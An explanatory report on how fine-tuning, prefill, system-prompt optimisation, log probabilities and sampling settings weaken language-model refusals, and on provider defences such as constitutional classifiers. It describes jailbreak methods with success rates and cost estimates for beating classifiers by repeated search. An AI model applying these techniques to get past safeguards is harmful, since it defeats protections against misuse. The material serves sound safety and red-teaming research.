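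In March 2025, Microsoft described the checks its fine-tuning service runs before and after training. The service first scans the training data and rejects files that contain too much harmful content. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the tuned model to see whether the model gives harmful responses.

Anthropic relied partly on the training process itself for safety. It said in its announcement, *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, that fine-tuning preserved the model's low risk of harmful outputs. The FAR.AI results contradict this for an attacker trying to remove the safeguards, though it may hold for ordinary customers.

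When FAR.AI ran its tests, OpenAI and Amazon, which hosts the tunable version of Claude, were screening fine-tuning jobs, but Google's Vertex AI service was not. Amazon's system blocked some jobs on Claude 3 Haiku, including all those without a jailbreak in the data, but FAR.AI still got tuned models with high harmfulness scores from both OpenAI and Amazon.

A provider that tests a fine-tuned model only with ordinary requests could also underestimate how much a customer has changed it. When the team sent such requests to a version of GPT-4 that they had tuned on a jailbreak, the training had little visible effect, because the model had mainly learned to comply when the jailbreak was present.

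Providers can also check a model's answers. Murphy and colleagues say that a simple output filter would have stopped the attacks they used on hosted models, and they criticise the companies for not having one. They add that no known method guarantees safety against more sophisticated attacks. Still, if the provider can block harmful answers from a model that no longer refuses, fine-tuning a hosted model gives an attacker less than the phrase "evil twin" suggests.

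### Which hosted models customers can tune now

OpenAI has made fine-tuning harder to get since these tests. It closed the service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and in July it shut out organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. The models on offer are old. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide listed the GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o and o4-mini. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, along with every version that customers have tuned. OpenAI doesn't cite safety as a reason for these changes in its notice.

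Google, by contrast, made fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models on October 19, 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. It also released four general-purpose Gemini 4 models on the platform in October and November, but did not announce fine-tuning for any of them.

| Service | Models customers can tune | Access | Known checks |
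|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o, o4-mini (August 2026) | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | Screening of training data (2025) and a test of the tuned model in 13 categories |
| Microsoft Foundry | Several, including GPT-5 | Restricted for GPT-5 | Screening of training data and a test of the tuned model (March 2025) |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite | Generally available | No screening of training data in the 2025 tests |
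| Amazon Bedrock | Several, including Amazon's Nova models and Claude 3 Haiku (June 2026) | Amazon's cloud customers | Screening of training data (2025) |

The entry for Google describes an older service, and the company may have added checks since. Its announcements of Gemini 3 tuning cover regions and encryption but don't mention safety screening, which is only weak evidence about whether Google has added it.

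Microsoft announced in May 2026 that customers it approves could fine-tune GPT-5. The method is reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training rewards the better ones. FAR.AI's hosted attacks used example answers instead, so their success rates may not carry over to this method. The Amazon entry comes from AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Claude 3 Haiku was a small model even when it came out in 2024.

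Most of the companies' strongest models are not on this list. An attacker can send prompts to GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 but has no advertised way to train them, so the argument that fine-tuning is the graver threat is currently hypothetical for these models. The argument is more realistic for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent model that any Google Cloud customer can tune, but the public attacks all predate it.

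Stanford HAI argued in a 2024 brief that a fine-tuning service brings the risks of a closed model close to those of an open one. The argument was reasonable when a customer could remove a widely used model's safeguards for 20 cents. But OpenAI's shutdown shows that a closed model still differs from an open one, because its provider can withdraw the service and every tuned version with it.

### Open-weight models

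When a model's weights are open, an attacker can fine-tune it without going through a training service, so nobody inspects the training data or tests the result. The developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. The attacker can also edit the weights directly to suppress refusals, without training on examples.

The extra access that fine-tuning requires is a small obstacle here. FAR.AI's training jobs on open-weight models averaged 15 minutes on H100s, high-end chips that many cloud companies rent out. An attacker doesn't have to manage the hardware, either. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (March 2026) announced a service that manages it for the customer. The models include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that FAR.AI had attacked the year before. Amazon could screen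 these jobs, but an attacker it turned away could train the same model elsewhere.

Developers have tried to make safeguards that withstand further training. Murphy and colleagues write that researchers have proposed many methods but have not shown any to be robust. They suggest that developers should assume that the safeguards fail completely and show that the model still could not cause severe harm. They had called this "evil twin" evaluation in February 2025. It includes testing the model before and after safety training, and attacking it with fine-tuning.

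OpenAI ran a demanding version of this test before it released the gpt-oss weights in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Besides removing refusals, they trained the model to be as capable as possible at hacking challenges and, with access to web browsing, at biology tasks related to creating threats. The tuned model still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

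This kind of test addresses the "evil twin" argument directly. The tester assumes that anyone can remove the refusals, then measures how much harm the model could do without them. In 2025, the company concluded that gpt-oss without refusals would let people do little more harm than they already could with other models. The tester also has to allow for better training methods and tools, because the weights will still be available when those improve. The test gets harder to pass as models become more capable, and a developer whose model fails can't fix the problem by training it to refuse more often.

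## The view that the provider's controls decide the outcome

A company that hosts a model can defend it with more than refusal training, and can change its defences while the service is running. People who hold the third view think these controls matter more than whether an attacker searches for prompts and settings or fine-tunes the model, because the attacker has to get past the whole service, not just the model.

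SecureBio tests AI models for biological risks. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of an OpenAI model with different safeguards. One benchmark measures whether the model will help someone evade the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on orders.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards of any kind | 0% |
| Biology classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
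| Biology classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

In the first version, the model itself refused almost none of these requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same test. An ordinary customer would not have noticed, because the classifiers blocked every request. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, 2026, and received updated versions a week later, before the public release on November 17. OpenAI could have made the same correction after release, but a developer cannot correct copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

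On this benchmark, the classifiers alone determined what a customer could get from the first version. SecureBio still considers the model's own refusals an important second layer, because attackers may get past the classifiers and providers may switch them off for trusted customers. A 100% refusal rate on a fixed set of requests is also weak evidence that an attacker who keeps rewording them would fail.

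### Settings that newer models reject

Developers can vary few settings on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the interface returns an error if a developer supplies a prefill, forces a tool call or tries to turn reasoning off. Anthropic also tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values of these settings also return an error.

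A tool call is a structured instruction that the model writes for other software, such as a search query or a command to run. When a developer forces a tool call, the model has to produce one instead of replying only in words. Like prefill, this lets the developer decide how the answer begins.

Anthropic introduced the restrictions over several releases. The restriction on sampling parameters began with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Fable 5 still accepted forced tool calls, but Fable 5.1 did not, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*.

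Fable 5.2 is also stricter about edited conversations. The interface returns the model's reasoning in blocks, which the developer's software sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. If the developer has changed the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message, the interface returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, discards the affected blocks. The blocks also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. These restrictions make it harder to combine the model's reasoning with a different context. They don't hinder a search like Best-of-N, because it starts a new conversation for each attempt.

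According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from their requests whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning is always on in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so these settings are never available for those models. The restriction doesn't apply to GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when developers turn reasoning off.

GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects requests to turn reasoning off, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory. The release entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) doesn't mention sampling parameters, but the rule for GPT-6 probably applies to GPT-6.2 Astra too.

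Google has been more permissive. In its developer guide for Gemini 3, which came out in November 2025, it strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 but lets developers change it. Developers can also adjust Google's safety filters in four categories (harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content), and on Gemini 3 these filters are off by default. Google always keeps some protections on, such as those for child safety. It may have changed any of these rules for the Gemini 4 models released in October and November 2026.

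| Provider and model | Date | Sampling parameters | Reasoning | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Developers should omit them; some values return an error | Always on, five effort levels | No prefill or forced tool calls |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | No custom temperature or top-p | Always on, five effort levels | No log probabilities |
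| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29, 2026 | No temperature or top-p | Always on, five effort levels | No log probabilities |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22, 2026 | Not with reasoning on | Optional | No log probabilities with reasoning on |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26, 2026 | Not with reasoning on | Optional | No log probabilities with reasoning on |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | Probably as for GPT-6 Astra | Always on | Probably as for GPT-6 Astra |
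| Google, Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Adjustable; Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 | Adjustable | Developers can adjust four safety filters |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a safety reason for its rules on sampling parameters in these guides, so the table does not show that the companies set those rules to keep attackers out. Google bases its advice on temperature on quality, warning that lower values can make Gemini 3 repeat itself or do worse on difficult reasoning. OpenAI does state a safety purpose for other controls. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, OpenAI lists automated checks to block harmful responses among its stronger protections against misuse.

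### What the restrictions leave open

The sampling restrictions do little to hinder a patient attacker. A model that doesn't accept a custom temperature still runs at its default, so repeating a request can produce a different answer. Best-of-N also doesn't depend on controlling the temperature.

Hiding log probabilities removes more information. An attacker can use them to see that a change to the prompt has made a refusal slightly less likely, even while the model is still refusing, which the refusal alone would not show. But Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* that an attacker can still optimise prompts when the interface returns only text.

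The restriction on turning reasoning off also does not fully prevent users from reducing it. Fable 5.2 determines when and how much to think, but the effort setting influences how deeply. Its predecessor would usually skip reasoning if the prompt asked for a direct answer. In Anthropic's tests, such a request did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, which suggests that it may still have some effect at the lowest level. The guide does not indicate whether less reasoning leads to fewer refusals.

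Reasoning makes a search more expensive because Anthropic bills it as output. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than Fable 5.1. If each attempt used a 200-token request and got a 300-token answer, 10,000 attempts would cost about $136 without reasoning. Adding 1,000 tokens of reasoning to each attempt would raise the total to about $536, which many attackers could still afford.

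Developers can still set the system prompt on all these models, and Anthropic directs them to it as the replacement for prefill. People must also be free to word their own requests, since a service that dictated what they could type would be of little use. FAR.AI's attack combinations used these same two parts of the input.

Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest restrictions can't explain that result, because GPT-5.6 Sol let customers turn reasoning off and Fable 5 accepted forced tool calls. Both companies were running classifiers on these models, and those classifiers and better refusal training are more likely explanations. Unlike SecureBio's test, FAR.AI's doesn't separate the effects of the two.

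An attacker can also use a previous-generation model with fewer restrictions on its settings. Claude Opus 5 accepts forced tool calls and lets developers turn reasoning off at most effort levels, and it costs less than Fable 5.2. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that several GPT-5 models rejected requests for log probabilities while GPT-5.1 still returned some. Restricting a setting only on the newest model therefore protects only the capabilities that the provider's older models lack.

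The rules can differ even for a single model. Developers can reach Fable 5.2 through Anthropic and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock, Fable 5.2 still accepts an older tool for controlling a computer, but the other services return an error. This difference has no obvious connection to safety, but it shows why a tester has to record both the model and the service used for each result.

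### How a safety classifier stops an answer

A classifier can check the request before the model answers, the answer as the model writes it, or both. Checking the request is quicker, but checking the answer has an advantage against repeated search. An attacker can scramble a request in thousands of ways, but a useful answer still has to contain the harmful information.

OpenAI says that classifiers for cyber and biological misuse run while its GPT-5.6 models generate an answer. The service sometimes pauses the answer for several seconds so that the classifiers can review it, then continues or blocks the rest. OpenAI warns that the classifiers may occasionally block legitimate work, particularly where attack and defence look alike at first.

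On Claude Fable 5.2, a blocked request comes back marked as a refusal, with a category such as "bio", so the developer's software can distinguish a classifier's decision from an answer in which the model itself declines. Measurements of refusal rates should count the two separately, because a combined figure would have hidden SecureBio's first result.

The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the system should allow and block. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers, including translated and disguised ones, and the team trains the classifiers on these. To cover a new danger, the company can revise the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

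That first system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier estimated after every token whether the answer would turn out to be harmful, so it could stop the answer partway through.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The new classifier evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless until it is read with the question. Running a large classifier on everything would take too much compute, so a check that needs very little compute screens all traffic first and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. Part of the system uses the main model's internal state, which adds almost no compute because the model has already produced it.

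### How well the classifiers perform

| | First version (2025) | Second version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers | One high-risk vulnerability found in about 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
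| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The robustness figures come from different kinds of test, so they don't show how much the second version improved. The reductions in cost and false refusals are clearer. An extra cost of nearly a quarter gives a provider a strong reason to limit classifiers to a few products, while 1% is easy to absorb. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handles ten million ordinary requests a day would still refuse 5,000 of them, most of them probably by mistake, since very few people ask for help with a weapon.

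Anthropic produced all of these figures about its own system. It also let the public attack the first version for a week in February 2025. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled and persistent person could do.

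A year later, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reported the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. This is the most serious evidence against relying on the classifiers, because the attack is a search and needs only black-box access. But the search sets off the classifiers many times, which gives the provider a chance to notice and block the account.

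How much a classifier slows an ordinary repeated search depends on what it misses. Let $p$ be the chance that the model gives a harmful answer on one attempt, and $q$ the chance that the classifier lets such an answer through. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-pq)^K$$

In the 2025 test, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which puts $q$ at about 5%. In the Best-of-N experiments, about 250 attempts per request were enough to get answers to half of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a classifier that missed 5% of harmful answers at random, a request of that difficulty would take about 4,900 attempts. At the prices of the time, the cost would rise from about $34 to about $660. An attacker with money could afford that, provided the provider didn't close the account during those several thousand attempts.

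But classifiers miss some kinds of answer more often than others. If a classifier reliably recognises the information that a particular request calls for, $q$ is close to zero for that request and more attempts won't help. An attacker who finds a kind of answer that it consistently fails to recognise may get through nearly every time. A provider can learn very little about either case from the average, so a good test would report results for each request separately, with many attempts at each.

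The classifiers' coverage matters as much as their accuracy. OpenAI's description for GPT-5.6 mentions only cyber and biological misuse, and Anthropic tested its classifiers mainly on chemical and biological weapons. If no such classifier covers fraud or harassment, only the model's own refusals can block a request for help with them. The third view is therefore strongest for the few kinds of harm that companies consider catastrophic.

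### What happens after a block

A false refusal is less of a nuisance if another model can answer instead. Developers using Fable 5.2 can request this with a fallback setting, which is still in beta. When a classifier blocks a request, the service sends it to a different model, which answers without access to Fable 5.2's reasoning. Anthropic permits two fallback models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and by default picks the one it recommends for the category of the block. The setting doesn't cover requests blocked as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which the developer still receives as refusals.

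Sending flagged requests to a second model makes sense if that model is less capable, because a wrong decision then does less damage. But the second model also has weaker protection. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on Opus 5 cover fewer categories than those on Fable 5.2. Opus 4.8 also did slightly worse than Fable 5 against Franco's fixed disguises.

Fallback gives an attacker little new, since anyone with an account can send the same request to Opus 5 directly. It's a bigger problem for measurement, because a tester who leaves it on may count an answer from Opus 5 as a failure of Fable 5.2, or conclude that a classifier missed a request it had blocked.

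### Customers who get looser controls

Both companies also give some customers access that others can't have. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass its verification programmes, such as one for cybersecurity. The previous versions of the two models differed only in their safeguards.

OpenAI has similar programmes. According to its changelog, approved security teams can use models trained for tasks such as reproducing vulnerabilities and testing exploits, and approved life-science organisations can use GPT-6 Rosalind for biological research.

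These programmes make strict classifiers less of a problem for users such as virologists and security researchers, who have an alternative when the ordinary model refuses. They also make the provider's vetting one of its safeguards. An attacker might gain more by impersonating an approved organisation or stealing one of its access keys than by using any combination of prompts and settings, and tests that only send prompts can't measure how hard impersonation or theft would be.

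## Which settings lower refusals most

In published tests, prefilling the model's response lowered refusals most, followed by changing the system prompt. Temperature and the other sampling settings had less effect and mostly helped attackers who tried each request many times. No study has compared all of these settings on the same models and requests, so this ranking is approximate.

### Writing the start of the answer

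*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest study of prefill, covering 50 open-weight models from six developers. It tested 23 kinds of prefill on 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each kind came in five versions, so an attacker who used them all made 115 attempts per request. An answer counted as a success only if one judge model labelled it harmful and another scored it at least four out of five for helpfulness.

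The team also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, to separate the effect of prefill from that of repetition. Repetition alone got DeepSeek-R1 to answer 83% of the requests, but most of the other large models they highlighted answered fewer. With prefill, the success rate approached 100% on nearly all of these models. The lowest was 75%, on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

An attacker may not need all 115 attempts. On five of the six large models, trying just the five versions of the best kind of prefill succeeded on from 74% to more than 90% of requests. Average success across all six models was 74% for the best kind and below 20% for the worst, so a developer who tests only one simple prefill could badly overestimate a model's safety.

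Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones. Prefilling GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning at first worked on only 25% of requests. Changing where the prefill went raised the success rate to at least 99%, but lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points. A prefill designed for this model worked on 92% of requests and lowered its score by less than 5 points.

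Several other reasoning models wrote the harmful text in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes. That makes sense for a downloaded model, whose user can read the reasoning, but it would overstate the danger on a hosted service that hides the reasoning.

The study also directly compares prefill with changing the weights, which is rare. The team tested copies of three models with weights edited to suppress refusals, and sent each request five times without a prefill.

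| Model | Edited weights, 5 attempts | Best prefill, 5 attempts | All prefills, 115 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.3% | 92.2% | At least 99% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | Over 90% | Close to 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | About 32% | 75% |

With five attempts each, prefill worked almost as well as editing the weights on two of the models, but much less well on the third. The comparison slightly favours prefill, because the team picked the best kind of prefill after seeing the results. A prefill tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking raised its figure from 32% to 55%, and a further change to the reasoning raised it to 84%.

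Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, considers prefill an unrealistic attack on a downloaded model, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. This is a good reason not to treat prefill as the worst case for open models. But prefill needs only a few lines of code and no edited copy of the model, so it may suit someone who wants one answer. It matters more on hosted services that accept it, because customers there can't edit the weights.

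### Rewriting the system prompt

Developers use programs called prompt optimisers to improve their instructions to a model. The program tries a prompt, looks at the score it earns and proposes a new one. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, took three standard optimisers and had them maximise harm instead of quality. The goal was a single system prompt $s^*$ that worked as well as possible across all requests:

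$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\big[J(x, M(s,x))\big]$$

Here $M(s,x)$ is the model's answer to request $x$ under system prompt $s$, and $J$ is a danger score assigned by GPT-5.1, from 0 for a clear refusal to 1 for detailed help. The optimisers used 150 requests, drawn evenly from two public collections.

| Model | Mean danger score at baseline | Weakest optimiser | Strongest optimiser |
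|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.774 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.090 | 0.477 | 0.792 |

The same optimiser was strongest on all four models. Shamsi and colleagues say the other two optimisers also ranked consistently, but in their table the order of those two reverses between the open-weight and commercial models. They also say the commercial models were safer at baseline, although Gemini's baseline score was by far the highest of the four.

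That baseline's system prompt already told the model always to answer, unlike in an ordinary deployment. The table therefore shows only what optimisation added to that instruction, and it may understate what an attacker gains from controlling the system prompt. Because there was no run without the instruction, it is unclear whether Gemini's high starting score came from the model or from the instruction.

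The scores may also overstate how well the optimisers worked. The optimisers were rewarded for any output that the judge rated as dangerous, whether or not it would help a criminal, and the same judge scored the final results. The team checked only 25 answers by hand and agreed with the judge's scores. Even if all 25 scores were right, the judge's error rate could be as high as about 12%.

It is also unclear whether the system prompts would work on new requests. The paper calls the 150 requests a training set and reports results on an "evaluation set", but never says that the evaluation requests were held out. If they were the same 150, the optimisers may have found prompts that suit only those requests. Chance is a smaller concern for the rises of 0.30 to 0.70 on Claude, Llama and Qwen, because the standard error of a mean over 150 scores between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.04. Chance could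 more easily explain Gemini's rise of 0.13.

If the results carry over, an attacker could optimise the prompt once and reuse it, unlike with Best-of-N. But all four models date from 2025, and FAR.AI's later search for universal jailbreaks, which also varied the system prompt, found none for Claude Fable 5.

### What log probabilities and prefill added in 2024

The best-known attack to combine several settings dates from April 2024. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) reported success rates of 96% to 100% on the leading models of the time. It tested 50 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4 rated it ten out of ten.

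The attack started with a handwritten prompt. If the interface returned log probabilities, a program then made random changes to a string at the end of the request and kept each change that made the model more likely to begin its reply with a word of agreement.

| Model | Prompt alone | With search guided by log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
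| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 0% | 100% |

Log probabilities contributed more than the table shows, because the team also used them to write the prompts. The team chose the rules in its standard prompt by checking how each one affected the first word of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer. That prompt failed completely on GPT-4o, and the team used log probabilities again to develop the version that reached 72%.

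Claude models didn't return log probabilities, so the team first reused text that they had optimised on GPT-4. This worked on 96% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet but on none to Claude 3 Opus or Claude 2.1. With prefill, which Anthropic's interface accepted at the time, success was 100% on all of them and no search was needed. (The figure for Claude 2.1 is too high, since about 20% of the successes that GPT-4 reported there were false.)

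Access to log probabilities and prefill therefore accounted for much of the attacks' success on models that resisted the prompt alone. Hiding log probabilities was not enough to protect Claude 3 Opus while prefill remained available. Anthropic and OpenAI have since closed these settings on their newest models, so the 2024 success rates are weak evidence of how vulnerable those models are. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that each model needed a somewhat different attack, so a fixed set of tests can make a model look safer than it is.

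### Safety prompts and instructions about the answer

Developers often use a system prompt to tell the model to be careful. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, measured how much this helps by switching the prompt on and off. They did the same with a line in the user's message with instructions on how to begin the answer. The model can ignore this line, unlike a prefill. They call the line an "instruction template", but it is unrelated to the chat template, which stayed the same.

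The tests covered seven open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and used 520 harmful requests. The table shows success rates for encoded requests.

| Model | Safety prompt on | Safety prompt off | Line on | Line off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 31% | 23% | Under 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Mistral-Anthropic 7B | 8% | 17% | 8% | Under 1% |
| Mistral-CAI 7B | 85% | 84% | 85% | 0% |
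| Zephyr 7B, trained on examples | 96% | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| Zephyr 7B, also trained on preferences | 12% | 10% | 12% | Under 1% |
| Vicuna 7B | No data | No data | 8% | 0% |

A short safety prompt was a weak and unreliable defence for the models tested. It reduced the attack's success rate by 5 to 9 percentage points on three models but gave no useful reduction on the other three with data. Against a different attack, which added a meaningless string to the request, it helped on four models but made Mistral-Anthropic more vulnerable (15% attack success with the safety prompt, 8% without).

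The line about the answer seems to have had a very large effect on the encoded requests, but the zeros without it are suspicious. Without the line, the example-trained Zephyr model answered none of the encoded requests but 54% of those with the meaningless string, so it probably failed to decode the encoded ones rather than refusing them. With the line, it may have opened with agreement and then written little of use, which a judge could still have flagged. The results for the meaningless string are more believable but mixed. The line raised success from 54% to 95% on that Zephyr model and from 9% to 30% on Vicuna, but lowered it from 33% to 19% on the other Zephyr model.

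Training mattered more than either switch. The second Zephyr model is the first with further training on preferences. In the same configuration, encoded requests succeeded on 96% of attempts against the first and 12% against the second. All seven models are old and small, so the percentages probably don't apply to current hosted models. But the differences are still a reason not to judge a model's safety from a single prompt configuration, as Machado and colleagues point out.

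### Temperature, seeds and limits on tokens

An attacker who changes only the sampling settings depends on chance, and the odds are better on some models than others. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent 100 plain harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The share of requests that succeeded at least once rose from 46% with 50 samples per request to 65% with 1,000. Success peaked at a temperature near 1 and dropped sharply above it, as the answers became incoherent.

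Changing the text achieved more. When Beyer and colleagues added an optimised string to each request, 50 samples were enough to reach 84%. By their figures, though, optimising the string took about as much computing as 23,000 extra samples. A much shorter optimisation, equal to about 460 samples, reached 64%, and at that level optimising the string and resending the request took roughly the same amount of computing. Optimisation also requires the model's weights, while anyone with an account can resend a request.

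Larsen's results suggest that raising the temperature makes refusals less consistent but not rarer on average. The highest temperature had the lowest share of fully compliant answers (3.0%), which Larsen suggests may be because answers were less coherent. About 25% of requests changed label at least once, but only 11% did when partial answers counted as refusals, so many of the changes were minor.

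Only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model (13%) produced a fully compliant answer within 20 attempts. Among those 454, the median combination needed two attempts on average, so an attacker using one of them hardly needs to search. The remaining combinations would take more than 20 attempts or might never work.

Raising the temperature may lower refusals more when the prompt has already weakened them. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes two small reasoning models trained to decide whether a request is safe before they start reasoning. Attack success on jailbreak prompts rose markedly once the temperature passed 0.8. Higher top-p and top-k values also raised it, but less.

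Top-k can still matter because it keeps a fixed number of tokens, however unlikely some of them are. In the example with three first tokens, a top-k of 3 would keep all of them, while a top-p of 0.9 would keep only "Sorry". *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) reports that a search of Llama-3.1-8B's possible answers found jailbreaks more often with top-k than with top-p, given the same amount of time.

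*Escaping Alignment* proposes a formula for how much temperature can do. It gives the chance of an unsafe answer to an altered prompt as

$$p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}$$

where $\alpha$ is the part of the model's resistance that doesn't depend on temperature and $\eta$ is the part that does. The value of $\eta$ varies with the alteration. Suppose that an attempt succeeds 1% of the time at temperature 1 and that $\alpha$ is 2.14, the average for one of the tested models. At temperature 1.5, the chance rises to 2.3%. If all of the resistance depended on temperature, it would rise to 4.6%. At temperature 0.5, it falls to 0.085% instead of 0.01%.

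In tests at four other temperatures, a version of the formula without the fixed part made errors four to seven times as large. The full formula doesn't account for garbled text, so it can't describe very high temperatures. The judge used for the main results was also unreliable. In a blind audit on one model, people agreed with only 14% of the judge's unsafe labels. The formula is therefore better evidence about how a judge's labels change with temperature than about how often a model gives harmful answers.

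The same experiments support the idea that the text matters more than the random draw. A simple probe read the model's internal state at the end of each altered prompt, before the answer began. It explained 69% of the variation in success between alterations of the same request.

### Compressed copies

People who run a model on a laptop or phone usually use a compressed copy. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values. Compression changes the weights, but it requires no training examples, and most users treat it as another setting.

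Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies and found no common direction.

| Model | Harmful continuations after a prefill | Compliance with jailbreak prompts, no prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Up 6.2 points | No significant change |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No change | Down 10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | No significant change | No significant change |

The first result depends on who labels the answers. The rise on Qwen2.5-3B was 6.2 points according to a judge model, but 19.4 points (margin of error 6 to 33) according to Kaya's own labels. The labels probably differed mainly because the study cut answers off at 128 tokens. Kaya counted answers that had clearly begun to help, while the judge model usually counted only those that had reached the harmful content.

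The Llama-3.2-3B copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the drop did not mean that it had become better at recognising harm.

To find out why the models differed, Kaya added other errors to the weights, the same size as the rounding error. Random and shuffled errors moved the results up or down by several points, but these changes averaged close to zero. Reversing the real rounding error reversed the direction of the estimated change, and doubling it made the change larger. The effect therefore comes from the particular rounding error in each copy, and the number of bits doesn't predict it. A popular 4-bit format from a different program didn't significantly change either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B.

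An attacker can't count on compression to weaken refusals, but could try several compressed copies of a model and keep the most compliant one. Even copies with the same overall refusal rate respond differently to individual requests. With a prefill, 8-bit copies changed the judge's label on 3% to 10% of requests without a significant change in the overall rate. For someone with one request, switching copies is a bit like sampling another response from the same copy.

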